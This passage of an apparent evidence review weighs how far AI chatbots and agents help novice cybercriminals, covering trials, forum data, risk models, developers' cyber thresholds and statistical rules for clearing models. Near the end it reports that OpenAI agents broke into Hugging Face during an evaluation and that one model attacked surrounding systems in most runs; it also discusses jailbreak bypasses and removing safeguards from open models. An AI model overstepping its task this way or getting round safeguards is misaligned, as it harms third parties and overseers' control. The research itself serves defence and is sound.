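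This is encouraging, but criminals also had less opportunity to misuse these models. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, less than three months before the end of the period the report covers, and access to Mythos Preview was restricted. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to another model, Opus 4.8. A criminal who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack might therefore get it from Opus, and the case could count as misuse of Opus.

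### Ways around the safeguards

An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Its users avoid monitoring and bans, and once they learn to remove a version's safeguards, they can keep using that version.

*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that safeguards will fail in the long term because people will pass around open models as script kiddies pass around hacking tools. It also claims that small open models, especially several working together, are just as good as the leading commercial ones.

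Hughes and colleagues report that forum members who turned to offline models found them slow, demanding to run and generally far less useful than commercial models. If so, safeguards on commercial models still did some good, because criminals who avoided the safeguards had to accept worse help. But that judgement may already be out of date. The DeepSeek model that helped the testers in *Beyond Automation* seldom refused security work, so a model can be good without strict safeguards.

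Commercial models have gaps as well: Che and colleagues found that models rarely refused a harmful project when each request looked harmless by itself.

Safeguards have also changed since much of the evidence was collected. All 832 people in the study by Guru and colleagues got some help from Claude before Anthropic banned them. Anthropic has since added systems to its most capable models that immediately block some requests, such as those for developing ransomware. Blocking a request should do more to stop a beginner than a ban that comes after the work is finished.

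### What field evidence can't show about unguarded models

Most of the field evidence describes criminals using models with safeguards on, so it can't show what they would do with the same models if the safeguards were off. Low misuse could mean that a model isn't much use to criminals or that its safeguards are working. A company that took low misuse as proof that safeguards were unnecessary, and removed them, might see misuse rise.

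Safeguards are easy to confuse with a lack of capability. Bloomberg's headline describes Fable 5 as a model "without cyber capabilities", but the article reports that Anthropic was releasing the same model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos. Fable 5 still had the capabilities, but a filter restricted their use. A year without any misuse of Fable 5 would be good evidence about the filter, but hardly any evidence about what criminals could do with the model without it.

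RAND's agent test also can't show how often a beginner with a real target would get the same help. Any safeguards the models had didn't stop the agent, but practice challenges give a model less reason to refuse than a real company's network would.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come after someone releases an open-weight agent that can do what RAND's agent did in April 2026. Researchers could rerun RAND's challenges to confirm that the agent was capable enough, then track beginners' attacks and the money beginners made from them.

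| If the main obstacle was | Attacks by beginners | Beginners' income | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little advantage over bought tools | Little change | Little change | Offenders replace bought tools with the agent |
| The business side | Rise | Little change | Stolen data gets cheaper or goes unsold |
| Safeguards | Rise | Rise | Little change after the release of equally capable guarded models |

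The comparison with guarded models is important because improvements in AI could increase attacks after any release. If attacks rose only after releases without effective safeguards, the lack of safeguards would be the likely reason. Comparing several releases of each kind would be best, since a single rise could have other causes, such as a newly discovered flaw in popular software.

AI companies' records would be misleading here because criminals who moved to the open-weight agent would disappear from them. The number of banned accounts might fall while attacks were rising. Researchers would need evidence from victims, police and decoy systems that attract attackers. They would also have to judge which attackers were beginners, preferably from seized files or interviews, because a skilled attacker using an agent can look much like an unskilled one.

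If Schneier on Security is right about how good open models already are, this experiment has begun. Hughes and colleagues analysed forum data up to 10 July 2026, so the first evidence to check would be the posts, prices and police cases since then.

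## How the two kinds of evidence can be combined

Researchers who study AI and crime can't run trials on real criminals, but they could borrow a method from epidemiologists, who often have to draw conclusions from studies that are all flawed. Epidemiologists can't assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they compare whatever trials, surveys and natural experiments they have.

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) explains how triangulation, or combining methods with unrelated errors, can strengthen a conclusion about cause and effect. Studies with unrelated flaws are much less likely to agree on the same wrong answer than studies that share a flaw.

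They ask researchers to check that every approach addresses the same question, and to allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the supposed cause. Researchers should also name each approach's main errors and, where possible, say whether each error raises or lowers the result. An effect is probably small if a method that tends to exaggerate it still finds little, and probably real if a method that tends to hide it still finds a lot.

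One of their examples shows why timing matters. Three kinds of study found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease, but the benefit was largest in genetic studies, smaller in long-term observational studies of large groups, and smallest in drug trials. Duration could explain the differences. People with genes for lower blood pressure had it all their lives (about 55 years on average), while the observational studies covered about 13 years and the trials about 5. The known errors couldn't explain the differences, because they would have inflated the results of the observational studies and the trials.

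Differences in tools and time may similarly explain some of the conflict between the trials and the evidence from criminal communities. RAND's volunteers had a 2025 chatbot for eight hours, while an offender in late 2026 may have had an AI agent for months.

Lawlor and colleagues also warn that studies that look different can share an error. A trial of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) and a study of genes that act on the same pathway would both mislead if that pathway also affected the heart in a way that didn't involve cholesterol. They advise against simply averaging the results of different approaches, because averaging assumes that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity.

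### Which way each kind of evidence is likely to err

| Evidence | Errors that make AI's help to novices look too small | Errors that make it look too large |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Short sessions, little practice with AI, outdated models | No bought tools for the control group, no defenders |
| Agent tests without novices | Nobody redirects an agent that gets stuck | Nobody misdirects the agent, and every task has a solution |
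| Forums | Successful people keep quiet or never join | Sellers exaggerate |
| Banned accounts | Companies miss some users and stop others early | Companies count alarming requests, whether or not an attack worked |
| Investigated cases | Cases take months to surface | Companies and police publicise striking cases and may overlook earlier skills |

Both kinds of evidence suggest that the chatbots of 2025 did not give most novices a large uplift. RAND's control group had no bought tools and its targets had no defenders, which should have made AI look more helpful, yet nearly everyone with AI failed the harder attack chains. On the forums, sellers had every reason to praise criminal chatbots, yet few buyers seemed satisfied. A large uplift could have been missed only if the time limit hid it in the trial and offenders' secrecy hid it on the forums. These errors are unrelated, so it would be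 quite a coincidence if both had occurred.

The two kinds of evidence disagree about the agents of 2026. RAND's agent test probably overstates what novices can do, and evidence from the forums probably understates it. Given these errors, we would expect the two sources to disagree whether the true uplift was modest or very large, so we can infer little about its size from the disagreement.

Some of the evidence is also less independent than it looks. RAND used the same challenges in its trial and its agent test, so if those challenges are a poor guide to real networks, both results are weaker evidence. Anthropic's account data and its case reports depend on the same detection systems.

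The hardest condition to meet is that every approach must address the same question. A trial measures how much better a person does with AI, while a forum study mostly examines whether crime has changed. A model of AI adoption can connect the two by estimating how much crime should change if the trial's result is correct.

### How a large effect can go unnoticed

Suppose 10,000 unskilled people each attempt two attacks a year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That makes 200 successful attacks. Now suppose AI triples the success rate of anyone who uses it. The total depends on how many people do:

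Successful attacks = people × attempts each × success rate without AI × [1 + A × (U − 1)]

Here A is adoption, the share of people who use AI for these attacks, and U is the uplift ratio, in this case 3.

| Adoption | Successes by AI users | Successes by everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| 25% | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 50% | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 100% | 600 | 0 | 600 |

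At 5% adoption, the tripling raises the yearly count of successes from 200 to 220. Chance alone could easily move a count of 200 by 14 or more in either direction, so an observer would have no good reason to think anything had changed. If only one successful attack in ten came to light, the observed count would rise from 20 to 22.

This can change quickly. If adoption doubled every three months, it would rise from 5% to 40% in nine months, and successful attacks per year would rise from 220 to 240, 280 and then 360. Most of the increase would come in the last three months, so researchers who stopped collecting data halfway through would greatly underestimate it. Adoption this fast is plausible, given how quickly forum members took up Claude for ordinary programming in early 2026.

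The same formula shows when a quiet field does count against a trial. Suppose researchers would notice if successful attacks rose by half. The adoption at which that happens is:

A = noticeable rise ÷ (U − 1)

For a tripling, this share is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. For a tenfold uplift it is about 6%, and for an uplift of 1.5 it is 100%. So if 10% of novices were using agents and attacks hadn't visibly increased, we could probably rule out a tenfold uplift in real attacks, but not a tripling. Researchers don't yet have a good estimate of how many novices use agents, and this is one of the most useful things they could measure.

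### A precedent from research on e-cigarettes

Tobacco researchers have used this kind of model to address a similar disagreement. Studies of individuals found that teenagers who used e-cigarettes were more likely to smoke later, but smoking among teenagers was falling. In *Unpacking the Gateway Hypothesis of E-Cigarette Use*, Shahab, Brown and colleagues (2022) simulated 50,000 people who decided each month whether to take up smoking or e-cigarettes. When they put in the effect estimated by the studies of individuals, the simulated smoking rate fell much less than the real one had. They concluded that e-cigarettes probably weren't causing that much smoking, and that the teenagers who tried them may have been more inclined to smoke anyway.

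The fact that cybercrime looks the same doesn't show that AI isn't helping novices, unless there is also evidence that plenty of them are using it. Some people made the same mistake about e-cigarettes, claiming that they couldn't lead to smoking because smoking kept declining as they became popular. *Gateway Effects*, an earlier paper on low-risk tobacco products, calls this fallacious, partly because e-cigarette use was still low compared with smoking. A small group of users can't change a national trend much, whatever happens to them individually.

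AI could also increase the number of successful attacks in two ways that the simple formula leaves out. It could lead existing attackers to make more attempts. If the 5% who use it made ten attempts a year instead of two, the total would be 340 instead of 220. It could also attract new people. If 2,000 newcomers joined with AI and made two attempts each, the total would again be 340. Counting successful attacks wouldn't show which of these changes had occurred, and a trial wouldn't detect either.

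Early adopters may also be more skilled than most criminals. At Hack The Box's 2026 competition, the stronger teams took up agents first. If criminals follow the same pattern, the first increase in attacks will be weak evidence of how much AI helps novices.

### SaferAI's nine risk models

Murray and colleagues built a much more detailed version in work led by SaferAI, an AI risk organisation. They modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from email fraud by an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to spying by a leading state's best cyber unit. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers and attempts, the chance of success, and the damage.

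The researchers first used incident reports, police figures and surveys to estimate the inputs to a model of yearly losses, assuming AI gives no real help. They then asked experts how each input would change if an AI could solve a particular hacking task and all the easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Finally, the researchers drew thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

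The model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies shows how much of this is judgement. These are some of its inputs for the world without AI:

| Input | Low, most likely and high estimates | What could replace the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this kind of attack | 1, 10 and 40 | Membership records seized from ransomware operators |
| Attempts per group per year | 75, 200 and 500 | Decoy systems, attackers' own logs |
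| Chance of getting in through a known flaw | 25%, 60% and 90% | Trials on simulated company networks |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 25%, 70% and 90% | The same trials |
| Chance that the victim pays | 15%, 30% and 50% | Records from insurers and ransom negotiators |

Murray and colleagues reached the figure of 10 groups by starting with about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assumed that roughly 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this kind, that 40% of those both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those got in by exploiting a software flaw. The 29% came from an industry survey, but they guessed the size of the groups.

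There were three estimates of the number of attempts per year: 150 based on the hours such an attack takes, 350 based on the number of known successes, and 400 based on how often a group would need a payment to stay motivated. The figure chosen was 200. The estimate of 350 assumes about 10% of attempts succeed technically. If the real rate were 5%, the same number of successes would imply 700 attempts.

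There would be 75 of these attacks a year worldwide if the number of groups and the attempts per group were both at the low end, and 20,000 if both were at the high end. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is so wide that field data on attackers and attempts could improve the model at least as much as another trial could.

Multiplying the most likely values for the chance of success at each of the nine uncertain technical steps gives an overall success rate of about 6%, or about 2% after including the chance that the victim pays. If 10 groups each made 200 attempts a year, victims would pay around 38 ransoms a year. This is only a rough check, because the full model uses the whole range of values for each input.

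### How much weight the SaferAI results can bear

The estimates of AI's effect rest on weaker evidence than the baseline does. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values.

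When human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger rise in total losses, in some cases more than ten times larger. Because the two groups disagree this much, their estimates can't settle how dangerous AI is.

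With the best AI of October 2025, the models showed higher expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in amateur email fraud, which is the only scenario about amateurs and rests entirely on simulated experts. This fraud involves tricking people rather than technical break-ins, so the result fits the forum evidence that AI caught on among some fraudsters. Across all nine scenarios, the models didn't consistently show AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

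The models also assume that every attacker makes full use of AI, that safeguards don't stop anyone, and that defenders don't adapt. In the simple model, this means 100% adoption and a total of 600 attacks, even if the real figure is currently nearer 220. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model. A separate factor for adoption would also make sense, and field researchers are best placed to estimate it.

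Trials could replace much of the judgement about success at individual steps. Murray and colleagues say that controlled uplift studies would ideally do this, but that they are expensive, can't be run realistically with elite state hackers, and can't measure models that don't exist yet. Trials also wouldn't help much to estimate the number of attackers. Some of the experts thought the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate wasn't technical, and noted that the ransomware group LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin.

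Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers mainly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree with each other. This is useful because people can argue indefinitely about whether "AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime", but if one person expects AI to double the number of ransomware groups and another expects no change, they can count the groups to see whose prediction was closer.

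### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory started with field evidence. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat researchers had recorded in over 20 countries. They used these and other incident records to choose seven typical attack chains, then looked for the bottlenecks in each, the stages where attackers struggle to make progress and defenders have the best chance of stopping them.

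Researchers measure the difficulty of each stage of an attack by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes, and by how hard it is to repeat on a large scale. Much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods, they keep a set of typical attacks, update it as criminals change their methods, and check whether each new AI model makes any part of these attacks easier.

AI that speeds up one stage of an attack saves more time overall if that stage is the bottleneck. For example, if an attack takes 50 hours and 40 of them are spent finding a way in, halving that stage cuts the total to 30 hours, while halving a 4-hour stage cuts it only to 48.

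Rodriguez and colleagues then wrote 50 new challenges covering different stages of an attack. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of them: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or help significantly with a high-impact one. That result is far out of date, since agents solved all of RAND's challenges a year later. The method is still useful, because rerunning the same 50 challenges on a current agent would show which stages have become easier since early 2025.

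They also found that other researchers had concentrated on how AI might help attackers exploit vulnerabilities, and had paid too little attention to how it might help them avoid detection and stay inside a network. Both matter for novices, who are probably more likely than experts to set off an alarm.

The framework has two gaps when applied to novices, though. To judge which attacks were likely, Rodriguez and colleagues relied partly on the activity of known advanced hacking groups, whose bottlenecks may be quite different from a beginner's. They also tested a model without people, so they could only infer how much time or effort it would save an attacker. A trial that recorded how long novices spent on each stage of an attack, with and without an agent, could fill both gaps.

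### What a joint study would look like

Researchers could design trials and field studies together from the start, so that each supplied what the other lacked.

To reflect the choice real offenders face, a trial needs a group with bought tools and participants who resemble those offenders. Field researchers could draw up profiles from court files and seized computers for the trial to match. If the trial can't recruit a matching group, the researchers could reweight the results to fit the profiles. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points for complete beginners and 20 for hobbyists, and the trial has equal numbers of both. The average gain is 11 points. If 80% of real low-skilled offenders are hobbyists and the rest are beginners, a better estimate is about 16.

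Researchers could repeat the same trial for each generation of models, keeping a core set of tasks, adding harder ones as agents improve, and including the previous generation's tool as a comparison. They could then check whether a jump in novices' results comes before a rise in attacks, and by how long. If results jumped in one year's trial but attacks hadn't risen two years later, despite wide adoption of the models, the trial would probably be measuring something that doesn't matter to criminals.

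Forum indicators chosen in advance could include the price and sales of services that bypass AI safeguards, the price of stolen access to company networks, and the share of beginners' questions that end in success. Sales would help explain a change in price. If bypasses get cheaper while sales rise, access is probably getting easier. If price and sales both fall, offenders may have lost interest or moved to open-weight models that don't need a bypass.

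In *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024) recommend registering such plans publicly, including the results that researchers expect if the cause is real and if it isn't. They also recommend a "negative control", a comparison that shares the same distortions but that the supposed cause can't affect. In their example, researchers who want to know whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child also look at the father's smoking. If the father's smoking is linked to the child's depression just as strongly, the cause is probably something else about the family. On crime forums, researchers could track a trade that AI agents should barely affect, such as stolen physical goods. If advertisements for these goods rose as fast as those for hacked networks, the forum might just be getting busier.

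Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. At present, an AI company may see a person's requests and a security firm may see the break-in, without either knowing that the same person is behind both. A useful entry would record the model and tool, the steps the AI helped with, whether the attack succeeded, and an independent judgement of the attacker's skill.

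The overlap between the two sets of records would also help estimate how many attackers have gone unnoticed. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch are marked. If AI companies know of 100 attackers, security firms know of 80, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 20, or 400. This estimate would be too low if careless attackers were likely to end up on both lists, and it would leave out people who run models on their own computers. It would still be better than treating the known cases as the whole population. The main obstacle is probably that the companies would have to protect the privacy of people who have not been convicted.

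Each part of the design could favour any of the three readings of the evidence:

| Study | Little has changed | AI helps unevenly | Agents put attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with bought tools | Agents add little to what the tools offer | Agents add a lot, but only for some people or steps | Most novices with agents complete attacks that defeat novices with bought tools |
| Repeated trials | The gain stays small as models improve | The gain grows mainly for skilled people | Novices' completion rates jump with new agents |
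| Forum indicators | Few sales, and beginners fail as often as before | Sales and successes rise in a few kinds of crime | Beginners report success, and stolen access gets cheaper |
| Shared database | Few attacks that needed AI | Mostly experienced attackers doing more | Many completed attacks by people whom outsiders rate as unskilled |

Shahab and colleagues also recommend that groups with different prior beliefs work together and agree beforehand on what would count as enough evidence for each side. Hughes and colleagues could do this with the RAND researchers. They might agree, for example, that a trial result doesn't carry over to crime if the trial finds a tripling of success and at least a quarter of low-skilled offenders are using agents for break-ins, but successful attacks still haven't risen by half. If attacks have risen by that much and the negative controls haven't moved, Hughes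 and colleagues would accept that something important has changed.

Applying such a rule would require knowing how many offenders use agents. Police could help by recording whether the computers they seize contain an agent's saved sessions. People who get caught aren't typical offenders, but a rough figure collected the same way every year would show whether adoption was closer to 5% or 50%.

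## What the evidence can say about capability thresholds

AI developers have to decide how to protect a new model before any criminal has used it, so they can't wait for adoption figures. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds to guide that decision. Trials and field evidence help only if they measure what a threshold refers to, and the thresholds for cyber risk refer to quite different things.

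### What the cyber thresholds refer to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels called High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

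- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on well-protected targets.

Both conditions describe what the model can do alone. A trial with novices would be at best indirect evidence about either of them.

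Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google doesn't put a number on "severe". It also doesn't specify who receives the help, although its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons names "low to medium resourced actors". A model could therefore cross the cyber threshold by helping only elite hackers, or by helping a great many novices if the total harm was large enough.

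Comparing with a world without generative AI is also getting harder, because some of the tools criminals sell are now AI-written. Anthropic has a similar problem with its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets no threshold of cyber ability at which safeguards become necessary. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe dangers, such as threats to human existence, and deals with legal requirements such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. The company does still restrict cyber help from its strongest models.

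| Framework | What the cyber threshold refers to | Evidence the developer uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | Attacks the model can carry out alone | Benchmarks and expert assessments, in the case of Astra |
| Google | Help that adds severe expected harm, whoever receives it | Tests, expert and outside assessments, monitoring after release |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | For other risks, a "strong argument" with no fixed set of tests |

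OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for cyber offence. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and with California law. It said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

None of the three developers' frameworks commits the company to act on a particular trial result. Anthropic dropped predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". These are reasonable points, but without fixed criteria it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has weighed the evidence properly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, criticises Google's framework for relying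 on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. The company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### How OpenAI judged Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, described test results from the previous few days and said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

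OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another version of the benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed serious browser flaws. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In the expert-led assessments, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits.

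This is suitable evidence for a threshold about what a model can do alone. A trial with novices would have taken months and would not have measured that. There could be no record of criminal misuse because criminals did not yet have the model.

OpenAI did use records from earlier models in other tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. The company also designed a test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a cyber evaluation. In the new test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs with its safeguards off, while Astra never did. That test concerns an AI overstepping its instructions, but developers could also build tests from cases of criminal misuse. If banned users of one model repeatedly got help with a particular step of an attack, the developer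 can test whether the next model gives more help with that step.

### Decisions before release, evidence afterwards

Hughes and colleagues' forum data end on 10 July 2026, four weeks before OpenAI first warned about Astra, so they can't show what criminals would do with it. The same problem comes up with every release, because developers have to make decisions about a new model when the field evidence covers older ones, usually with safeguards on.

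Model abilities can change a great deal in the meantime. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Even a complete record of what criminals did with the earlier model would have been a poor guide to what they could do with the later one.

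Developers can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. This should show how useful the model is for defence and how often its safeguards get in the way. It will show much less about misuse, because OpenAI chose people it trusts.

A developer could also record a forecast of misuse before each release and compare it with what happens. If it overestimated misuse for several models in a row, it would have a reason to lower its next forecast, though a large jump in ability would make the past less relevant. Google's framework already allows for this kind of learning, since the company considers past incidents when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

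Waiting for field evidence is most dangerous with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards after evidence of harm appears. In tests of models up to February 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. AISI cautioned that this may not hold for the larger advances made since. If it does, a developer that restricts a leading model has only a few months before criminals can get similar help from an open-weight one.

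### Different decisions need different evidence

Developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which safeguards it needs, and whether those safeguards work. Evidence that suits one of these decisions can be misleading for another.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer should test it with safeguards off, using a test that matches the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level requires tests of the model alone. A threshold about novices would require a trial with novices, and Google's threshold also requires estimates of how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Field evidence can prove that an older model is dangerous if a criminal demonstrably needed it for a serious attack. But the lack of such a case can't show that the model is harmless, because its safeguards may have prevented one.

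Field evidence is much more useful for choosing safeguards because it shows what offenders ask for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful help. Records of banned accounts and investigated attacks can make these scenarios more realistic. In Guru and colleagues' study, for example, the few banned users who got Claude's help to move through a network had higher risk scores than the rest, so a developer might watch for that activity especially closely.

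Trials could also compare possible safeguards. Researchers could give one group of novices a model that refuses dangerous requests and another group a model that answers them but alerts a monitoring team. The developer would learn which version helps novices less, and could repeat the trial with defenders to see which version obstructs them less.

Developers need tests before release and field evidence afterwards to check whether safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to jailbreak its models for cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That's a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice, attempts aren't independent, one answer rarely completes an attack, and OpenAI has other filters that may catch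 someone who persists. Its system card also reports tests against attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes these only if it resists every attack in a series.

Field evidence comes from models with safeguards, which is an advantage after release, when developers need to check how well those safeguards work. Developers can combine their own records with outside evidence, such as what criminals pay for a bypass, because misuse that a safeguard does not detect will also be missing from those records.

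### Why a null result may not clear a model

A safety decision depends on whether the data are compatible with a dangerous effect. The usual significance test doesn't establish this, because it only tests whether the data are compatible with no effect.

A model can be cleared only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its uplift is below the threshold. This table applies the rule to invented results, with a threshold of 10 percentage points. The first row repeats the earlier example based on RAND's easiest attack chain.

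| Estimated uplift and interval, in percentage points | Statistically significant? | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (−1 to 37) | No | Unresolved |
| 3 (−3 to 9) | No | Below |
| 4 (1 to 7) | Yes | Below |
| 12 (3 to 21) | Yes | Unresolved |
| 20 (12 to 28) | Yes | Above |

Significance is no guide to the last column. One of the results that clears the model is significant and the other isn't.

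Clearing a model of crossing a capability threshold takes a large trial. Suppose 12% of novices complete an attack with or without AI, so the true uplift is zero. Researchers would need about 275 people in each group to have a 95% chance of getting a confidence interval for the uplift that ends below 10 percentage points. RAND's trial was much smaller. Its results on the harder chains come closer to clearing the chatbots of 2025, but researchers couldn't use them to clear an agent released the following year.

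The rule also needs a threshold in units a trial can measure, and "additional expected harm at severe scale" isn't one. If AI changes only the success rate, a developer could convert an acceptable amount of harm into an acceptable uplift:

Acceptable uplift = acceptable extra harm ÷ (attempts per year × share of attempts using the model × damage per success)

Suppose a developer treats $500 million a year in extra losses as the limit. Offenders make 20,000 attempts a year, use the model for a quarter of them, and do $1 million of damage each time they succeed. The largest acceptable uplift in their success rate is 500 ÷ (20,000 × 0.25 × 1), or 10 percentage points. If they used the model for half of their attempts, the acceptable uplift would fall to 5 points. A trial whose interval had an upper end of 8 points would show that the model was within the limit in the first case, but would be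 inconclusive in the second.

A developer can't interpret a trial against this kind of threshold without field evidence, or at least a guess about what it would show. The calculation also has to allow for uncertainty in every input. A cautious developer would use high estimates of attempts and adoption, and add the damage from any newcomers the model attracts.

OpenAI tested whether Astra respects restrictions, and states in its system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Similarly, a cyber trial in which few people succeed does not establish that few would succeed in other settings.

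### A threshold method from weapons research

Researchers studying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks have gone further than cyber researchers in turning a threshold into a statistical rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that a team at Amazon developed with the company Nemesys Insights. The study is also an example of a developer using a human trial to make decisions about a model before release.

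The method specifies in advance who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack are in scope, and how much improvement counts as "material uplift". The study had 527 participants, who wrote attack plans but didn't carry them out. One group had only a search engine, a second had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether the writers had used AI.

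A result counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and the improvement was at least 10% of the scoring range. Both conditions had to hold for creating a plan and for improving one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, yet in all four fields reviewers rated some of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's (from 19% of those reviewed in biology to 69% in chemistry). Rating a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do with them.

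Amazon added training and filters to deal with the radiological result, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. Cyber researchers should likewise set their criteria beforehand and repeat the test after adding safeguards.

The decision rule is better suited to avoiding false alarms than to clearing a model. A small or lucky result won't count as uplift. But a study that is too small can also miss a true uplift, and the model would then be rated "not exceeding" the threshold.

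An invented example shows how often a study could miss real uplift. Suppose 45 people use a model and 90 don't, roughly the group sizes for each field. Scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and the researchers correct for 20 comparisons. If the model truly improves scores by 10 points, the minimum that matters, the study will report material uplift only about one time in five. If the true improvement is 15 points, the study will still miss it about 40% of the time. These figures cover only help with creating plans, and the result must also hold for help with improving them.

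An attacker might need just one kind of help. In the chemical part of the study, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, but not enough to count as material uplift. A first screening would be safer if it treated either kind of help as a warning and cleared a model only when the upper end of the interval is below the minimum. A retest after adding safeguards should meet the same standard.

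A cyber version would need other changes too.

| Part of the method | CBRN study | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People with little training in the relevant science | Novices, hobbyists and experienced attackers, with separate results |
| Comparison | A search engine | Search and bought tools, plus the agent working alone |
| Outcome | Experts' scores for written plans | Completed attacks on simulated networks |
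| Scale of harm | Mostly attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties | Losses and disruption, including the total from many small attacks |
| Real-world yardstick | How often known attempts succeeded | Success rates from investigated attacks and decoy systems |
| Minimum improvement | 10% of the scoring range | An uplift worked out from expected harm |

Measuring whether people can successfully attack a simulated network would be a real improvement on asking experts whether a plan would work. Cyber researchers can run such tests safely, but nobody can ethically test a plan for a weapon by carrying it out.

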